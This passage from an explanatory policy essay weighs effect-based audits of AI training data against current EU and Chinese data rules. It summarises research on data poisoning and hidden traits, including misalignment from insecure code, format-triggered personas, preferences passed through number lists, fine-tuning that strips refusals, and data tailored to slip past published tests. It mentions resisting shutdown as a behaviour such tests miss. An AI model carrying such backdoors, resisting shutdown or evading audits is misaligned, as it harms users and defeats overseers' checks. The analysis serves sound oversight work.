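An ordinary datasheet has no heading for the measured effects of training, although they could go under "uses". NCSC-NZ advises organisations to keep an AI bill of materials, a list of an AI system's components. Linking the audit to that list would help the company find every model trained on the data if a problem appears later.

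### When the audit expires

The audit's record of who wrote the data stays valid as long as the file does not change. The content screen also stays valid when the company changes its model, but the company should repeat it when the law changes or researchers discover a new kind of harmful text. Results measured with the learner become outdated sooner than either of these.

A new learner requires new row scores and a new trial, even if it is only the next version of the same model. This is a particular problem for API customers if the provider updates a model without renaming it, so the record should include the exact model version.

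A new training recipe also requires a new trial. For example, a company that switches from full fine-tuning to a small LoRA adapter could bring out a hidden preference that its earlier trial did not show.

A change in the mix can matter even if the new data is harmless, as when current bird names greatly strengthened the effect of old ones. The NSA guidance says that verification and validation are necessary each time new data or user feedback enters a model. Repeating the full audit for every small addition would be impractical, so the company could run a short test after each one and a full trial once the additions in total exceed a limit set in advance, such as 5% of the mix. But small additions can also matter. The 220 examples that may have taught Tulu 3 to credit Ai2 with other companies' models made up only about 0.02% of its data.

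## What data rules ask for now

Neither the European Union nor China requires a company to run a trial like the one above before it trains on a dataset. Their current rules mostly concern what the data contains or where it came from. Where they address harmful effects, they mostly rely on tests of the finished model. The table sorts the main duties.

| Rule | Content | Origin | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
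| Article 10 of the EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | Developers must manage how and where they collect data | Developers must look for biases likely to harm health, safety or rights |
| EU public summary, for general-purpose models | General description of steps to remove illegal material | Main datasets, websites and models that generated data | None |
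| EU code of practice, voluntary | Reviews for signs of poisoning, as one option | Lawful web crawling | Filtering data that may cause unwanted behaviour, as one option; tests of the finished model |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025, for public AI services | Numerical limits on unlawful or harmful items | Licences, collection records and supplier commitments | Tests of the finished model |

### High-risk systems in the EU

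Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Ordinary chatbots normally aren't included. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce those biases.

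The bias duty comes close to a rule about effects, because a bias matters under it only if it is likely to hurt someone. The duty also applies to the dataset as a whole, so it would cover the biographies in Pan and colleagues' experiment, where every row was accurate and only the proportions were wrong. But a developer could comply by studying the data's statistics, since nothing in the article requires training a model to see what it learns. Only a very broad reading of "bias" would cover insecure code or old bird names.

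No developer has to comply with Article 10 yet. The EU had planned to apply most of the Act from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment came into force six days earlier. Another firm's guide, Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, lists the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that serve as safety components in regulated products. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and a greater compliance burden than expected.

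The same amendment contains a more direct test of effect, though only for one kind of harm. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. If a system could foreseeably produce such images, its provider needs adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list data cleaning as one possible safeguard, and they count a safeguard as adequate if it matches the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevents such output or makes it sufficiently unlikely. A provider that deletes the offending pictures must therefore also show that this worked. It may not work, because *No Safe Dose* found that training on pictures that four judges had labelled safe still raised unsafe output. The passage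 on safeguards is in the recitals, which help courts interpret the law but do not create duties of their own.

### Public summaries of training data

The EU requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). This has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for not publishing a summary.

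Most of the form covers where the training data came from. Providers name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the websites they crawled, ranked by amount of content. Small firms can list the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. Providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of data, and they give the amount of text only as one of three ranges. The middle range is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The form has no question about how the data affects a model, because the Commission's stated aim is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights.

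Providers must name any general-purpose model on the market that generated synthetic training data for them. This could still help with hidden traits, because a reader could check whether that model shares a base with the new one, which makes subliminal learning much more likely. But providers don't have to disclose that model's instructions, so a model told to love owls would be listed the same way as a copy without that instruction. They also need to give only a general description of a private dataset bought from a third party, unless its name is already public.

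### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Its copyright chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025), commits them to copying only lawfully accessible works when they crawl the web. The safety and security chapter comes closer to the question of effect, but it applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led its drafting say on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers.

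The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) suggests filtering "data that might result in undesirable model propensities". Its example is written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. This wording defines bad data by its effect on the model. But filtering is only one of eight suggested safety measures, and the code gives no method for finding such data.

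Elsewhere, the code lists reviews of training data under "model-independent information", along with web searches and expert interviews. Its example is a review for signs of poisoning or tampering, which a developer can do without the model. The label does not fit a review for harmful effects, because the same data can affect two models very differently.

Companies that sign this chapter also commit to testing their models before release, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. If they deliberately change a model in a way that undermines their earlier case for its safety, for example through more post-training, they must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the new version. The tests could reveal that a dataset had damaged the model, though not necessarily which dataset.

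### China's limits

China's standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document from 2024. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the registration of services that can shape public opinion.

A provider must sample each source, such as a website, a data seller or an open dataset, before and after collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider cannot use that source. The term covers 29 kinds of risk, including incitement to subvert the state, pornography, discrimination and copyright infringement. The provider must then filter all the data. People must review at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Automated tools must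 check at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that must pass.

The rules on origin are stricter than the EU's in some ways. A company can use purchased data only if the seller provides commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, along with supporting documents, and the company must review both. A companion standard calls for source information on every sample and, for AI-written fine-tuning data, details of the model that wrote it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. The seller in the audit example could hardly comply, because it would not name the model.

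It is less clear how well these rules work in practice. The introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's English translation, expresses doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### What a dataset that passes could still do

The manual check is a statistically sound measure of content. If 4.5% of a large dataset broke the rules, a random sample of 4,000 items would pass only about 7% of the time. The automated check depends more on the tool, which the standard does not specify. All the moderation tools compared in *Safety-Flag* wrongly flagged more than 2% of safe items, so a completely safe dataset of similar difficulty would fail with any of them. But Llama Guard 3 flagged less than 0.5% of the rows in Pan and colleagues' easier data.

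Suppose a Chinese company buys the 52,000 rows from the audit example. At a pass rate of 96%, up to 2,080 of them could be openly harmful. That is about 20 times as many as He and colleagues needed to undo most of Llama 2's refusals, though they used no other data.

Data that looks harmless would pass much more easily. Alpaca's lists, the number sequences that transmit a preference for cats, and the old bird names contain almost nothing on the list of risks. The standard would probably exclude 4chan because far more than 5% of its posts are likely to be abusive, even though adding a small share of them to the training data made Li and colleagues' model easier to detoxify.

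The standard's separate tests of the finished model would catch some of the damage. Assessors ask at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. Llama 2 would clearly fail after training on He and colleagues' 100 Alpaca lists.

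The standard could miss other effects. The full dataset in the audit example raised misaligned answers from 2% to 5.1%, which would be well within the 10% allowance if the test questions gave similar results. The list of risks describes harmful text, so it has no entry for resisting shutdown. Ordinary test questions would also miss a persona that appears only when a user asks for an unusual format. The standard requires providers to check regularly for backdoors but doesn't specify how.

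### What an effect-based rule would have to name

A rule based on harmful effect would have to fix everything that can change the measurement. For example, it might read:

> The supplier must use the attached recipe to fine-tune the named reference model ten times on the dataset and ten times on a matched control. On the listed tests of honesty and refusal, the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase in bad answers must be below one percentage point.

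Using the buyer's own model as the learner would give a more relevant answer, but the supplier may not have access to it and would need to run a new test for every customer. One test on a public reference model can serve every buyer. As with a seller's certificate, a failure would be a useful warning, but a pass would be weaker evidence. The rule could require a pass on several reference models of different sizes, but this would cost more, and regulators would have to replace the models as they became outdated.

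The recipe has to specify how the supplier trains the model and for how long. Feng and colleagues' number lists would pass under full fine-tuning but fail with a small LoRA adapter, so the rule should probably require both training methods.

The behaviours have to be specific enough to measure, so any list will leave some out. The rule could also require an open-ended search, like the one in the EU code, and a further test of anything the search finds.

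How much change a rule permits depends on which model it uses for comparison. If the rule compares the trained model with the original, ordinary Alpaca data would fail almost any limit on the drop in refusals. If it compares the trained model with one trained on similar instructions, Alpaca might pass, but the rule would then accept the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does.

The number of runs determines how often harmless data fails by bad luck. Let s be the standard deviation between runs and d the permitted increase. To give a dataset with no effect an 80% chance of passing, the supplier needs roughly

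> runs of each version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

The table uses a permitted increase of one point and $120 per run, the average price of a fine-tuning job in Egler and colleagues' study.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs of each version | Cost of both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 2 | $480 |
| 1 point | 16 | $3,840 |
| 3 points | 142 | $34,080 |

These are minimums, because the formula ignores sampling error within each run and assumes the supplier already knows s. The ten runs in the example rule would be enough for a stable test, but on a test with a standard deviation of 3 points, the rule would fail about nine in ten harmless datasets.

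### Arguments for and against

The main argument for an effect-based rule is that it would test for the harm lawmakers want to prevent. Content can be a poor substitute. Removing the fifth of the Tulu 3 training data that looked least safe, for example, left a model almost as easy to jailbreak as before. The European Parliament and Council already judge data cleaning by its results when the harm involves intimate images, and a similar test could apply to dishonesty or to a model's failure to refuse harmful requests. Many developers may also train on the same popular dataset, so one good test by its supplier could save each of them from having to discover the same fault. But the rule could not replace laws on privacy, copyright or illegal material, which matter whatever a model learns.

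Cost is a serious objection to requiring effect tests. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act partly to reduce the burden of compliance, noting that most EU companies are small. They were not discussing effect tests, but someone who gives away a dataset is even less able than a small company to pay for 284 training runs. Exempting small datasets would be a bad solution, because 100 Alpaca rows can do a lot of damage. It would make more sense to fund the tests publicly, or to make the company that trains and sells the model responsible for them.

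Suppliers could also adjust their data to pass a published test. Dubiński and colleagues' blends of insecure code and ordinary chat would pass a test with the usual questions, because the misalignment showed mainly when a prompt asked for a Python string. Keeping the questions secret would not prevent this, and neither would updating them every month, as the Chinese standard requires for its own tests, because questions in an ordinary format would still miss the problem. The tester has to read the dataset and write questions that resemble it.

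A more basic objection is that regulators should test finished models rather than regulate the data. Such a test uses the actual model, training recipe and data mix, so nobody has to choose a reference model or guess what other data the buyer will add. The EU code largely takes this approach, defining its risk levels by what a model can do.

This is a good argument for making the final decision on the finished model, but not for ignoring the data. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent detected almost no attacks when it could only question the models, and detected more once it could also read the training data. A regulator who tests only models would still need to see the data to know what to ask. The European Commission's code allows for this, since signatories must use what they learn from sources such as data reviews when they design their tests. But that commitment applies only to the few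 companies with the most advanced models, and a much smaller company can do the kind of fine-tuning that caused most of the damage in these experiments.
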